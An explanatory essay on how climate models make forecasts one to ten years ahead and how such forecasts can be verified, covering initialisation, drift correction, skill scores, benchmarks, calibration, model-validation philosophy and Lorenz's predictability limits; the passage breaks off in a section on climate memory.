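# How well climate models predict several years ahead, and what track record would show it

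## What a climate model is and what a forecast several years ahead requires

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice by applying physical laws to a grid of cells that covers the planet. Scientists have used such models for decades to estimate how much the world will warm over a century if greenhouse gas emissions follow a given path. Since 2007 they have also used the models to forecast the climate of the next one to ten years, which they call decadal prediction even when the forecast covers a single year. These forecasts are of averages, such as the global mean temperature over a year or the rainfall of the Sahel over five, not the weather on a particular date.

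### How the simulation moves forward

In a fairly coarse global model, the cells are about 100 kilometres across, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018), an explainer from a climate news site, and dozens of layers extend up through the atmosphere and down through the ocean. For each cell of air, the program stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The equations of fluid motion determine how differences in pressure accelerate the air and water. Other equations track the energy that arrives as sunlight, the heat that radiates out to space, and the heat that water absorbs when it evaporates and releases when it condenses.

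No known formula solves these equations for a whole planet, so the program approximates the solution iteratively. It works out how fast each quantity is changing, uses that rate to estimate the state a short interval later, and repeats the calculation from the new state. A common interval for the atmosphere is 30 minutes, which makes 48 steps a day and about 175,000 steps in ten years. Once a forecast run has begun, no new observations correct it, and a small fault in the equations affects every step.

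The length of the time step is a compromise between stability and computing power. *Time Steps*, by the developers of a climate model that the public can run, explains that the calculation becomes unstable and the program stops working roughly when air can cross more than one cell in a single step. A wind of 50 metres per second covers 90 kilometres in half an hour, nearly the width of a 100-kilometre cell. Finer grids therefore tend to need shorter steps as well as more cells, which helps explain why doubling the resolution takes around ten times the computing power, by Carbon Brief's estimate.

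Much of what matters for climate is smaller than a cell. A thundercloud may be ten kilometres wide, but the cell around it has only one average temperature and one average humidity. The program has to estimate from these how much cloud the cell contains and how much rain falls. Modellers call such an estimate a parameterisation. *Parameterizations*, by the same developers, describes some of their schemes as quite reliable and others as far less well understood. Partly because of these approximations, every model settles into its own climate, which may be a degree too cold in one ocean and too wet over one continent.

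Some models also simulate the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, sea, soil and plants. Scientists call these earth-system models.

### Forcing and internal variability

Besides a starting state, the modeller must give the model a record of forcings, the outside influences that change the climate's energy balance. Forcings include greenhouse gases, changes in the sun's output, and aerosols, which are fine particles from burning fuel and volcanic eruptions that reflect sunlight.

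The climate also fluctuates when no forcing changes, and scientists call these fluctuations internal variability. Some natural changes are forced rather than internal. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, counts volcanic eruptions as a forcing in its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021).

Three examples of internal variability come up constantly in decadal prediction. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific east of the date line that returns every two to seven years or so and alternates with a cold phase, La Niña; both disturb temperature and rainfall far beyond the Pacific. Atlantic multidecadal variability is the slow swing of the North Atlantic's surface temperature between warmer and cooler decades, strongest in the waters south of Greenland. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents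 that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold, dense water south at depth. It moves a great deal of heat, so a change in its strength can warm or cool the North Atlantic for years. (Forcings can affect the Atlantic too, and separating the two causes there is difficult.)

How much internal variability matters depends on the place and the time span. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton estimated that it is the largest source of uncertainty in a single region's temperature over the next few years, and the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt republished their estimate for general readers in *Decadal predictions* (2009). Over longer periods the fluctuations average out, while model errors and uncertainty about future emissions grow. Warming should be much larger than any internal fluctuation by the 2080s, but both matter over a decade, when uncertainty about emissions is relatively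 unimportant, according to *Predicting the Climate for the Next 10 Years* (2007), an article on the website Scitizen by members of a team working on ten-year forecasts at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service.

### Projections and initialised predictions

A projection simulates how the climate responds to an assumed path of forcing, and it does not start from the current state of the ocean. *The Decadal Climate Prediction Project (DCPP) contribution to CMIP6* (Boer, Smith and colleagues, 2016) sets out a protocol for the world's modelling centres in which these runs begin in 1850, from a long simulation of the pre-industrial climate, and continue to 2030 with historical forcings and then an assumed scenario. Each run produces El Niños, but their dates are unrelated to those of the real ones. Averaging ten runs largely cancels them out, leaving mostly the response to forcing.

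An initialised prediction uses the same model and forcings as a projection but starts from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. If the tropical Pacific is cold on the launch date, it is cold in the model. Researchers hope the run will then follow the real internal fluctuations for a while, as well as the forced warming. Projections had not been designed to follow those fluctuations. *Improved Surface Temperature Prediction for the Coming Decade* (Smith, Cusack and colleagues, 2007) presented a Met Office system that aimed to predict both.

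From the beginning, the Met Office team ran simulations both with and without an observed starting state. In slides titled *Hadley Centre Decadal Predictions*, Smith, Dunstone and colleagues describe 80 launch dates, four a year from 1982 to 2001, with four ten-year runs from each. A parallel set had the same forcings but no observed starting state, so any advantage of the first set has to come from the observations.

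### How forecasters make a prediction

Forecasters first put the observed state of the climate into the model. For the atmosphere this means winds, temperatures and surface pressure. For the ocean it means temperature and salinity, both at and below the surface, because together they determine the water's density, and differences in density help drive the large currents. The ocean matters most, since its conditions can persist for months or years after the details of the weather have become unpredictable. It also has the poorest records. Satellites measure the surface, but before about 2003, as Schmidt pointed out, measurements from below it were sparse outside a few well-travelled routes. Argo, an international array of drifting floats, has since provided much of the missing data.

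Forecasters then run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce an ensemble. The climate system is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one, and a single run shows only one of many possible futures. The spread among the runs indicates the uncertainty, and their average shows what they have in common. Forecasters often combine several models as well, because runs of one model all have that model's faults. They estimate the probability of an event as the share of runs in which it occurs. Hermanson, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *WMO Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update*, used more than 100 runs for 2021 to 2025. About 40% of the runs contained at least one year more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, and they took that share as the chance of such a year. Only a record of past forecasts can show whether such shares match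 real frequencies.

Then there is drift. Suppose that some patch of the North Atlantic averages 10.0 °C in reality and 9.0 °C in the model's own climate, and that the thermometers now read 10.6 °C. (The numbers are invented.) There are two ways to start the run:

- **Full-field initialisation** sets the patch to the observed 10.6 °C. The model begins close to reality and then slides towards its own 9.0 °C, whatever the real ocean does. Schmidt likens this to an elastic band that someone has pulled aside and let go.
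- **Anomaly initialisation** takes only the departure from normal, 0.6 °C, and adds it to the model's normal, so the patch starts at 9.6 °C. This reduces the slide. But if the model has the Gulf Stream in the wrong place, the added warmth may sit on the wrong side of the current, and the mismatch can jolt the simulated ocean at the start.

The Met Office's 2007 system used anomalies. Boer and colleagues judged that neither method has a clear advantage and left the choice to each modelling centre.

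Both methods leave an error that changes as the run goes on, and forecasters remove it by subtraction. They rerun the model from many past dates and find its average for each lead time, the interval between the launch and the period forecast. With $Y_{kj\tau}$ for the raw value in run $k$, launched at date $j$, at lead time $\tau$, and $\{Y\}_{j\tau}$ for the average over the runs launched together, the correction is

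$$\bar{Y}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\{Y\}_{j\tau}, \qquad Y'_{kj\tau} = Y_{kj\tau} - \bar{Y}_\tau$$

where $N$ is the number of past launches. The observations undergo the same treatment with their own average. To continue the invented example: if past runs averaged 9.3 °C in their fifth year and the new forecast gives 9.7 °C for its fifth year, the forecast is for water 0.4 °C warmer than usual. Nobody reports the 9.7.

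This subtraction assumes that the error depends only on lead time. If the model also warms faster or slower than the real world, the error changes from one start date to the next, and the subtraction removes only part of it. The correction may also remove some of the variability that the forecast was meant to capture, because full-field runs mix drift with the climate signal. This problem motivates *Comparison of full field and anomaly initialisation for decadal climate prediction*.

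The forecast is given as an anomaly, a difference from the average of a stated reference period. For example, the *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update 2026-2035*, published in May 2026 by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather and climate agency, puts the global mean temperature of each year from 2026 to 2030 between 1.3 °C and 1.9 °C above the 1850–1900 average. It gives an 86% chance that at least one of those years will be warmer than 2024, the warmest year on record.

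The choice of reference period can matter a good deal. Thermometers were few in the nineteenth century, so the 1850–1900 average is uncertain. Hermanson and colleagues took it to be 0.68 °C below the 1981–2010 average, but other datasets gave values from 0.61 °C to 0.75 °C. Using those values instead would change their 40% chance of passing 1.5 °C to as little as 25% or as much as 65%, with the same forecast.

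### Hindcasts and real-time forecasts

A hindcast is a model run started from a past date. A forecaster starts the model from the observed state of, say, late 1960, runs it for five or ten years, and compares the result with what happened. A real-time forecast is published before anyone could know the outcome. The standard protocol supplies hindcasts with the forcings that actually followed, including volcanic eruptions, which no forecaster could have had at the time.

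Hindcasts are plentiful because a computer can produce them on demand, though they take a lot of computing. Boer and colleagues asked each participating centre for a launch every year from 1960, with ten five-year runs per launch. Sixty launches come to 60 × 10 × 5 = 3,000 simulated years, or some 53 million half-hour steps. A single real-time forecast of the same design needs only 50 simulated years, but forecasters have to wait for the years to pass, so real-time forecasts are scarce. The Met Office team launched its first published decadal forecast from conditions in June 2005. Only two complete decades, or four five-year periods that do not overlap, fit between then and late 2026. Yearly launches add more forecasts, but neighbouring ones cover mostly the same years, so they are far from independent tests.

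### The start of the field

The Met Office paper of 2007 and a German-led one in 2008 brought decadal prediction wide attention, and the European project ENSEMBLES had several groups run hindcasts to a common plan. These hindcasts were small by later standards. *Comparing the UK Met Office Climate Prediction System* (Liu et al., 2011) describes three runs per launch, with one launch every five years from 1960 to 2000. By 2009 decadal forecasts were part of the plan for CMIP5, the fifth round of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the results. In 2010 the Met Office began to collect real-time forecasts from other centres through an informal exchange. The WMO made the arrangement official in 2017 by establishing a Lead Centre for Annual to Decadal Climate Predictions, which has issued public updates since 2020.

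In 2009 Schmidt thought there were theoretical reasons to expect forecasts several years ahead to be useful, but that nobody yet had a good sense of how useful they would be in practice. There is now enough evidence to look for an answer, though it probably differs from one forecast to another. The same model runs can produce a forecast of global temperature averaged over five years and a forecast of next year's rainfall in southern Spain, and success with the first is no reason to believe the second. The question is therefore which quantities the models can predict, averaged over how large an area and how long a period, and at what lead time.

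## How to judge a forecast: scores, benchmarks and criteria

To judge a forecast, we need to know exactly what it predicted. Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, ask the tester to state the variable, the time horizon and the information the forecaster had, as is routine in general forecasting research. What the forecaster knew matters because hindcasts usually receive the actual emissions and eruptions, which gives them an advantage over real-time forecasts. Fildes and Kourentzes accept known emissions in a test of ten-year forecasts but suggest that eruptions can count as noise.

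A forecast's score also depends on the period and area over which it is averaged. Goddard, Kumar and colleagues (2013) proposed a common set of tests for decadal hindcasts in *A verification framework for interannual-to-decadal predictions experiments*. They score year 1, years 2–5, years 6–9 and years 2–9 separately, so that readers don't assume a good score for the whole decade holds for every part of it. They also score each forecast twice, once on the grid of the observations and once after smoothing over boxes of 10 degrees for temperature and 5 degrees for rainfall. Smoothing removes local noise and usually raises the score, but many users need forecasts for a single place.

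### Correlation

Suppose a forecaster has made $n$ forecasts. Let $H_j$ be the forecast launched at date $j$ (normally the average of the ensemble) and $O_j$ what happened, each as a departure from its own average over all $n$ cases. The correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j H_j O_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j H_j^2 \;\sum_j O_j^2}}$$

The correlation between forecast and outcome is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on the size of the swings, so a forecast whose ups and downs are ten times too large can still have a correlation of 1. Goddard and colleagues therefore describe correlation as a measure of potential skill, meaning the skill the forecast could achieve if someone corrected the size of its swings.

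The bigger trouble in a warming climate is the trend. Take an invented case: over 50 years the real temperature rises by 0.02 °C a year, with random fluctuations around that line that have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. A model has the same trend and fluctuations of the same size, but its fluctuations are unrelated to the real ones. A straight line of that slope over 50 years has a variance of $0.02^2 \times (50^2-1)/12 = 0.083$, and the fluctuations add 0.01 to each series. Only the line is common to both, so

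$$r \approx \frac{0.083}{0.083 + 0.010} = 0.89$$

Despite the high correlation, the model's output contains no information about whether any given year will lie above or below the trend line. Subtracting the trend from both series reduces the correlation to about zero. With fluctuations of 0.3 °C, closer to those of a single region, the shared trend alone still produces a correlation of 0.48. A high correlation may therefore reflect only the trend. Getting the trend right has some value, but extending a straight line through past temperatures can often do that too.

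### Squared error

The mean square error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, and the mean square skill score compares it with the error of a simple rival forecast, the benchmark:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (H_j - O_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MSSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_H}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast only as accurate as the benchmark scores 0. The scale is lopsided because a forecast with half the benchmark's squared error scores 0.5, while one with twice the benchmark's squared error scores −1.

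If the benchmark is the average of the observations over the same period, the score splits into two parts. With $s_H$ and $s_O$ for the standard deviations of forecast and outcome,

$$\mathrm{MSSS} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_H}{s_O}\right)^2$$

The second term, the conditional bias, lowers the score when the forecast's swings are the wrong size for its correlation with the observations. If a model gets every rise and fall right but makes each one twice as large as it should be, then $r = 1$, $s_H/s_O = 2$, and the score is $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as forecasting the average every time. A forecast with $r = 0.5$ and swings of realistic size also scores 0, but it rises to 0.25 if the forecaster halves all its swings. Squared error therefore favors smaller swings when the forecaster is unsure, which is one reason forecasters score the ensemble average rather than a single run. But this score ignores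 the spread of the runs, so stating the uncertainty honestly does not improve it.

### Benchmarks

In forecasting, skill means improvement over a benchmark. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, stress that skill is a property of a system that makes repeated forecasts, so a single forecast cannot strictly be called skilful. Meteorologists traditionally use two benchmarks: persistence, which assumes no change from the latest observation, and climatology, which is the long-term average or the range of past outcomes.

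The same forecasts can score well or badly depending on the benchmark. In the invented example above, the model's squared error is 0.02, because its own fluctuations and the real ones each contribute 0.01. The 50-year average has a squared error of 0.093, so the model scores 0.79 against it. Against the trend line, whose squared error is only 0.01, the same forecasts score −1.

A forecaster who simply repeats the temperature of five years before lags by 0.1 °C, has a squared error of 0.03, and scores 0.68 against the average. If the evaluator first subtracts each series' own average, as the usual drift correction does, the lag disappears and the score rises to 0.79, the same as the climate model's. A longer record inflates the scores further. Over 100 years of the same warming, the model would score 0.94 against the average, because the average is further from the temperatures at either end.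 Goddard and colleagues warn about this inflation and suggest that researchers also look into scoring the change since the launch date, although they did not make that part of their framework.

A toy experiment by Risbey and colleagues separates the two sources of such scores, the observed starting conditions and the warming trend. They used a simple statistical model of yearly temperature in place of a climate model and treated one of its runs as reality. With an observed start and no trend, the score against climatology was high at first and fell to zero after about five years. With a trend of 0.02 °C a year and no observed start, it began at zero and rose steadily. With both, it began high, dipped, and then climbed again. The late climb happened because the climate had moved away from the old average. The initial conditions had stopped helping by then, so the climb doesn't show that forecasts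 get better further ahead. Since real forecast centres often use the past three decades as their reference, Risbey and colleagues expect a temperature forecast launched today to have this sort of skill almost automatically.

So what would be a fair benchmark? A reasonable answer is the best simple forecast that someone could have issued on the launch date. This rules out a trend line fitted afterwards, since nobody had it at the time, but it allows a trend fitted to earlier years. There are some other candidates:

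- **A blend of persistence and climatology.** Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the value at launch and the value at the target date, and $s^2$ the variance. Without a trend, the average has an error of $s^2$ and persistence one of $2(1-\rho)s^2$. A forecast of $\rho$ times the current anomaly has an error of $(1-\rho^2)s^2$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the two traditional benchmarks tie, and the blend beats both by a quarter. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had known of the blend's advantage for decades and had hardly used it.
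- **Dynamic climatology.** For a five-year forecast, take every five-year change in the historical record and add each one to the present temperature, which gives a whole range of outcomes with probabilities. Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models*, want climate models to face empirical models as well as each other, because that contest shows where the physics adds information. In a conference talk, Suckling and Smith argue that dynamic climatology is the more suitable opponent when the climate is changing.
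- **The same model without an observed start.** This is the benchmark Goddard and colleagues use to find out whether initialisation helps. Both sets of runs contain the warming trend, so the trend inflates the score less.

Comparing a forecast with an uninitialised projection is useful but can mislead. Suppose a model warms by 0.04 °C a year while the real climate warms by 0.02 °C. If both start at the same temperature, the projection is 0.8 °C too warm after 40 years. A run that starts from the observed temperature is only 0.1 °C too warm after five years, and scores 0.98 against the projection. But a forecast of no change would also be off by 0.1 °C, in the other direction. The initialised run did better than the projection because it started from the current temperature. Beating the projection can also mean little if the projection is bad enough. Goddard and colleagues found a region of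 eastern Africa where one system's initialised temperature hindcasts did better than its projections but were still much worse than using the average as the forecast.

Fildes and Kourentzes want a forecast to beat its rivals and also to "encompass" them, which in their field means that mixing in a rival would not make the forecast any more accurate. A climate model might have smaller errors than a statistical trend, yet the average of the two might have smaller errors still. In that case the trend method contains something that the model lacks, and the model's builders have something to fix.

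### Scores for probabilities

Many decadal forecasts are probabilities, and these need scores of their own. The oldest score in common use for them goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, from the US Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or do not, let $p_j$ be the probability given and let $x_j$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Then the Brier score is

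$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j - x_j)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The WMO's forecast of an 86% chance that at least one year by 2030 will be warmer than 2024 scores 0.02 if one is and 0.74 if none is.

The ignorance score uses a logarithm. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, define it as

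$$\mathrm{IGN} = -\log_2 p(\text{outcome})$$

and average it over many forecasts. The units are bits, and lower is better. An outcome to which the forecaster gave 100% costs nothing, 50% costs one bit and 25% costs two. The WMO's forecast will cost 0.22 bits if one of the years is warmer than 2024 and 2.84 bits otherwise. Only the probability of what actually happened counts.

The difference in ignorance between two forecasts can be interpreted in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler spreads her money over the outcomes in proportion to her forecast probabilities, and the house sets its odds from another forecast. Her money grows by a typical factor of $2^W$ per bet, where $W$ is the house's average ignorance minus hers. If she has an advantage of one bit, she typically doubles her money with each bet, and if she has a disadvantage, she eventually goes broke.

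The penalty for an outcome that the forecaster called impossible is infinite. This comes up in practice because an event can easily occur in none of ten runs, which would give it a forecast probability of zero. To avoid this, Roulston and Smith add one imaginary run and split it equally among the possible outcomes. A yes-or-no event that occurs in none of ten runs then gets a probability of $0.5/11$, or about 4.5%, and the penalty if it happens is about 4.5 bits. An infinite penalty seems about right for insurers, since a disaster that the forecast ruled out is the sort that bankrupts them, though one can object that it is too harsh for an honest mistake.

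The Brier and ignorance scores can disagree about which of two forecasters is better. Roulston and Smith consider an event with a true probability of 25%, one model that says 5% and another that says 47.5%. Working out the expected scores gives:

| Forecast probability | Expected Brier score | Expected ignorance (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (the truth) | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.228 | 1.14 |
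| 47.5% | 0.238 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |

The 5% model is the better of the two by Brier score, but it is worse than tossing a coin by ignorance score, because it gives far too low a probability to something that happens one time in four. The ignorance score is probably closer to what people care about in a forecast of rare and damaging droughts.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than their real opinion. A score that simply equals the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome may seem natural, but it is not proper. If she believes an event has a 60% chance, she expects a score of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 100%, so she can expect to score higher by exaggerating.

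For a continuous quantity such as temperature, Goddard and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score. With $F(x)$ for the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $x$, and $X$ for the outcome,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge X]\right)^2 dx$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and lower values are better. It gives credit for a near miss, which the ignorance score does not. However, it can be too forgiving. For example, a forecast might give even odds to a strongly warm and a strongly cold Atlantic, and almost no probability to anything in between. If the outcome falls in the middle, the forecast gets the best CRPS it could get for any outcome, even though it gave that one almost no probability.

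### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies: events that forecasters give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and ranges that they say will contain the outcome nine times out of ten do so. (Forecasters' usual word for this is reliability. Earth scientists also say "calibration" for the tuning of a model's parameters to fit data, which is something else entirely.)

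One way to check an ensemble is to compare its spread with its errors. Goddard and colleagues explain that in a well-calibrated system with enough runs, the average standard deviation of the runs around their mean should equal the typical error of that mean. If the spread is smaller than the errors, the forecast is overconfident. In the two prediction systems they used as illustrations, past errors gave better probabilities than the spread did, for both temperature and rainfall. Forecasts such as the 40% chance of a year above 1.5 °C rely on this spread.

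A forecaster whose average is wrong should also widen the range. For bell-shaped forecasts Roulston and Smith work out the best width as

$$s_{\text{forecast}}^2 = s_{\text{true}}^2 + \text{bias}^2$$

so if the real uncertainty is 0.1 °C and the centre is off by another 0.1 °C, the best standard deviation to state is 0.14 °C. This only compensates for part of the damage, and a forecast with a smaller bias still scores better.

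A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If a region has a dry year one year in four, a forecaster who says "25%" every year is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything new. The Brier and ignorance scores account for this because they also improve when the probabilities move towards 0 or 100% in the right years. An uncalibrated forecast may still contain a lot of information, which a correction could recover if there are enough past cases to estimate the correction.

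### How many forecasts it takes

There usually are not. Suppose that a system issues 90% ranges for five-year averages, and that we are going to check ten periods which do not overlap and whose errors are independent. If the ranges are right, the chance of $k$ misses is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k}$$

which makes three or more misses happen 7% of the time. If the ranges really cover only 70% of outcomes, three or more misses happen 62% of the time. So if we agree to reject the system at three misses, we have a decent chance of catching a seriously overconfident forecaster, but a 38% chance of letting one through. And ten periods of five years take fifty years.

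Four periods, or twenty years, provide much weaker evidence. A well-calibrated system gets all four right 66% of the time and the overconfident one 24% of the time, so a clean record favours the well-calibrated system by less than three to one. Telling them apart reliably would take about 30 periods, or 150 years. Over that many periods, the well-calibrated system has a 7% chance of six or more misses, and the overconfident one has a 92% chance.

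Forecasters can get more cases without such a long wait, but each method has a drawback. Launching a forecast every year mostly adds forecasts that overlap. Counting many regions adds cases that are related, because neighbouring regions warm and cool together. Using shorter averages makes the forecasts harder and tests something different. Most of the field uses hindcasts, but whoever built the model already knew what had happened in the years being predicted. These methods have some value, but they supply fewer independent cases than the number of forecasts suggests.

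The shortage also makes corrections unreliable. Proper practice is to estimate a correction without using the case it will be applied to. When Goddard and colleagues considered doing this for their probability forecasts, they had so few hindcasts that errors in the corrections made the corrected forecasts noticeably worse than the raw ones. Their maps can also mislead. If we test a thousand places where the forecasts have no skill at the 5% level, about fifty will look significant by luck, so a map with a few small patches of "significant" skill may show no real skill.

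Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"*, raised the same point against Fildes and Kourentzes, whose statistical methods had held up well against a climate model. The commentary observed that the results changed a lot with the period and the lead time, suspected that every score was very uncertain, and concluded that nobody could yet tell which method was better. It recommended scoring averages over five or ten years instead of single years, since decadal models might be able to predict those. This criticism seems fair, and it also means that the record is too short to show that the climate model is better. A single decade is also too short for judging projections. Risbey and colleagues point out that the observed ten-year trend can be zero or negative during steady warming, depending on the start and end years.

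### Can anyone validate a climate model?

Some critics doubt that more data would settle the matter. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true, because natural systems are open. A person might say, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home," and then go out in the rain because of a death in the family. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, and a model of an aquifer or the atmosphere is always incomplete in the same way. Agreement with data does not prove a model true either. Finding her at home does not show that it is raining, and two errors in a model may cancel and produce the right answer for the wrong reasons.

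Oreskes and colleagues support their argument with evidence from hydrology, where hydrologists sometimes go back years later to check models that had fitted past data well. In a review of five such checks, no model had accurately predicted the future. The models usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not expected a change in conditions. In several cases, they had fitted the model to a record too short to cover the natural range of conditions. Oreskes and colleagues also object to the common practice of tuning a model on half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. Typically the second half does not fit and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second half becomes tuning data too.

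On this view, observations can confirm a model to some degree, and more so when they are many and varied. This is a good argument against calling a model "validated". But it applies to every empirical model, including the ones that forecast tomorrow's weather, so it does not help tell a good forecasting system from a bad one.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Scientists usually know from the start that a model is false, because they deliberately simplify it, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that it is true. Roughly, she defines a model as adequate for purpose $P$ in a type of situation if using it in such situations is very likely to achieve $P$. The type of situation includes who uses the model and by what method. For example, an ocean that is a degree too cold might not matter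 to forecasters who subtract the model's average error, but it could make the model inadequate for predicting whether sea ice will form.

In Lloyd and Parker (2009), *Confirmation and Climate Models*, Elisabeth Lloyd argues that a climate model becomes more probable when it fits first one variable and then another. Parker replies in Parker (2009), *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, that such fits might confirm that the model is adequate for certain purposes, but do not confirm the model itself. If Lloyd is right, a good record on global temperature should make us more confident in the same model's rainfall forecasts, whereas on Parker's view we need a separate reason to think that the temperature record bears on rainfall. I think rainfall forecasts should have their own test even if we don't fully accept either view.

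Climate scientists already work in Parker's way to some extent. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a conference abstract, some models in CMIP6, the sixth round of the shared experiments, gave much higher estimates of future warming than decades of earlier research had. Scientists gave those models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them for some other variables.

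Parker separates direct tests from indirect ones. A direct test samples the situations in which people will use the model, such as published five-year forecasts of the quantity in question. An indirect test samples different situations, and its value depends on how closely they resemble the ones of interest. She also counts how a model is built as evidence. For example, a model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot predict changes in ocean currents, and we can know this without running it.

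Past accuracy shows that a method worked under past conditions, but greenhouse gas concentrations are now leaving the range in which anyone could have tested it. Fildes and Kourentzes, who otherwise put accuracy first, concede that the ordinary tests of forecasting research are not sufficient here. They say modellers also need "white-box validation", which means checking a model's parts, such as the link from emissions to concentrations, against theory and observation. A trend line has no such parts and will keep rising at the old rate whatever happens to emissions. This is the best argument for using a physical model even if it is only as accurate as the trend line on past data.

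But physical grounds do not guarantee accuracy. Fildes and Kourentzes cite energy and economic forecasting, where critics found large, detailed models to be poor forecasters. They also cite an experiment in which variants of one climate model responded to doubled carbon dioxide in extreme ways, some by cooling, although all rested on the same physics. The argument from new conditions is also weaker at five years than at eighty. Risbey and colleagues think the climate of recent decades is close enough to today's for hindcasts to be informative about forecasts up to a decade ahead, but leave open whether they are informative about the distant future. Keenlyside adds that a model that succeeds over a decade may not succeed over a century, because slower processes such as carbon-cycle feedbacks become important.

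### Six criteria

Put together, these demands give a test that a forecast several years ahead can pass or fail:

1. **Fixed target.** The forecaster states the quantity, area, averaging period and lead time before seeing any results.
2. **Published in advance.** The forecast is on record before anyone knows the outcome.
3. **Better than a fair benchmark.** It has smaller errors, or better probability scores, than the best simple forecast available on the launch date. In a warming climate, this has to include the trend.
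4. **Calibrated.** Outcomes fall inside the stated ranges, and events occur, about as often as the forecaster said.
5. **Enough independent cases.** There are enough separate periods or regions to tell a good system from a lucky one.
6. **Holds when conditions change.** The forecasts have survived some change in conditions, such as a large eruption or a shift in the rate of warming, or there are physical grounds to expect that they will.

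The second and fifth criteria currently conflict. Published decadal forecasts go back only to 2005, so they will not cover ten separate five-year periods until 2055. Until then, most of the cases have to come from hindcasts, whose makers already knew the outcomes.

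## Theory and idealised experiments: how far ahead climate can be predicted

The record of published forecasts will stay short for decades, but theory can show which forecasts could succeed. Weather forecasts lose nearly all their value after about two weeks. Climate models solve much the same equations, so a useful five-year forecast has to rely on something that changes more slowly than the weather, or on a change in forcing.

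### How an average can outlast the weather

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz 1975) put the absolute limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at a few weeks. In the simulations of the time, a small error in the starting state doubled every two to four days. Errors in eddies too small for the model's grid reach full size within a fraction of a day, and after a day or so they have caused errors of about 1 °C and 1 metre per second in the larger weather patterns. At one doubling every three days, an error of 1 °C grows to 8 °C in nine days, although the growth slows as errors get large. Better measurements can't extend the limit much, because the small-scale errors would return within a day.

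But the errors stop growing once a forecast is about as wrong as a weather map picked at random for that time of year. The model still produces realistic weather after that, with about the right number of storms and heatwaves but on the wrong dates. A five-year average doesn't depend on those dates. If a warm Atlantic or extra carbon dioxide makes mild winters more common, the average temperature rises, and a forecaster can predict that without knowing when each storm will arrive.

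Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the first kind estimates how the climate will evolve from its present state, such as whether the next decade will be warmer than this one. A prediction of the second kind estimates how the climate's statistics would differ under other conditions, such as doubled carbon dioxide, without predicting the order of events. Projections are of the second kind, while initialised predictions are meant to combine both. Lorenz added that an answer about doubled carbon dioxide becomes a forecast only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double. It is easy to predict carbon dioxide concentrations five years ahead, but impossible to predict volcanic eruptions, which also affect the climate.

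Lorenz argued that knowing the climate's present state can't help prediction indefinitely, because the climate doesn't repeat itself exactly. The limit may depend on the averaging period. He suggested, as possibilities rather than estimates, that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. The limit depends on how slowly large errors approach their maximum, so the growth rate of small errors isn't enough to determine it.

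Lorenz saw two things that could make climate fluctuations slow. One is a part of the system that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature. The other is a tendency to stay in one regime for a long time and then switch to another, even though nothing in the system obviously has to change slowly. The second possibility is hard to rule out, and a researcher who overlooks it could attribute a fluctuation to the ocean when it had some other cause.

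If the starting state affects the climate for decades, a single simulated decade is weak evidence of the effect of carbon dioxide, because the starting state may have caused much of the difference. The simulation has to run for longer than the starting state's influence lasts. Lorenz thought this probably required too much computing power, but modellers now have enough.

### Memory and trend in numbers

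Suppose that the correlation between one year's temperature anomaly and the next year's is 0.6, and that the climate has no other memory. The value is only illustrative. The best forecast for $k$ years ahead is then $0.6^k$ times the present anomaly:

$$0.6,\quad 0.36,\quad 0.22,\quad 0.13,\quad 0.08$$

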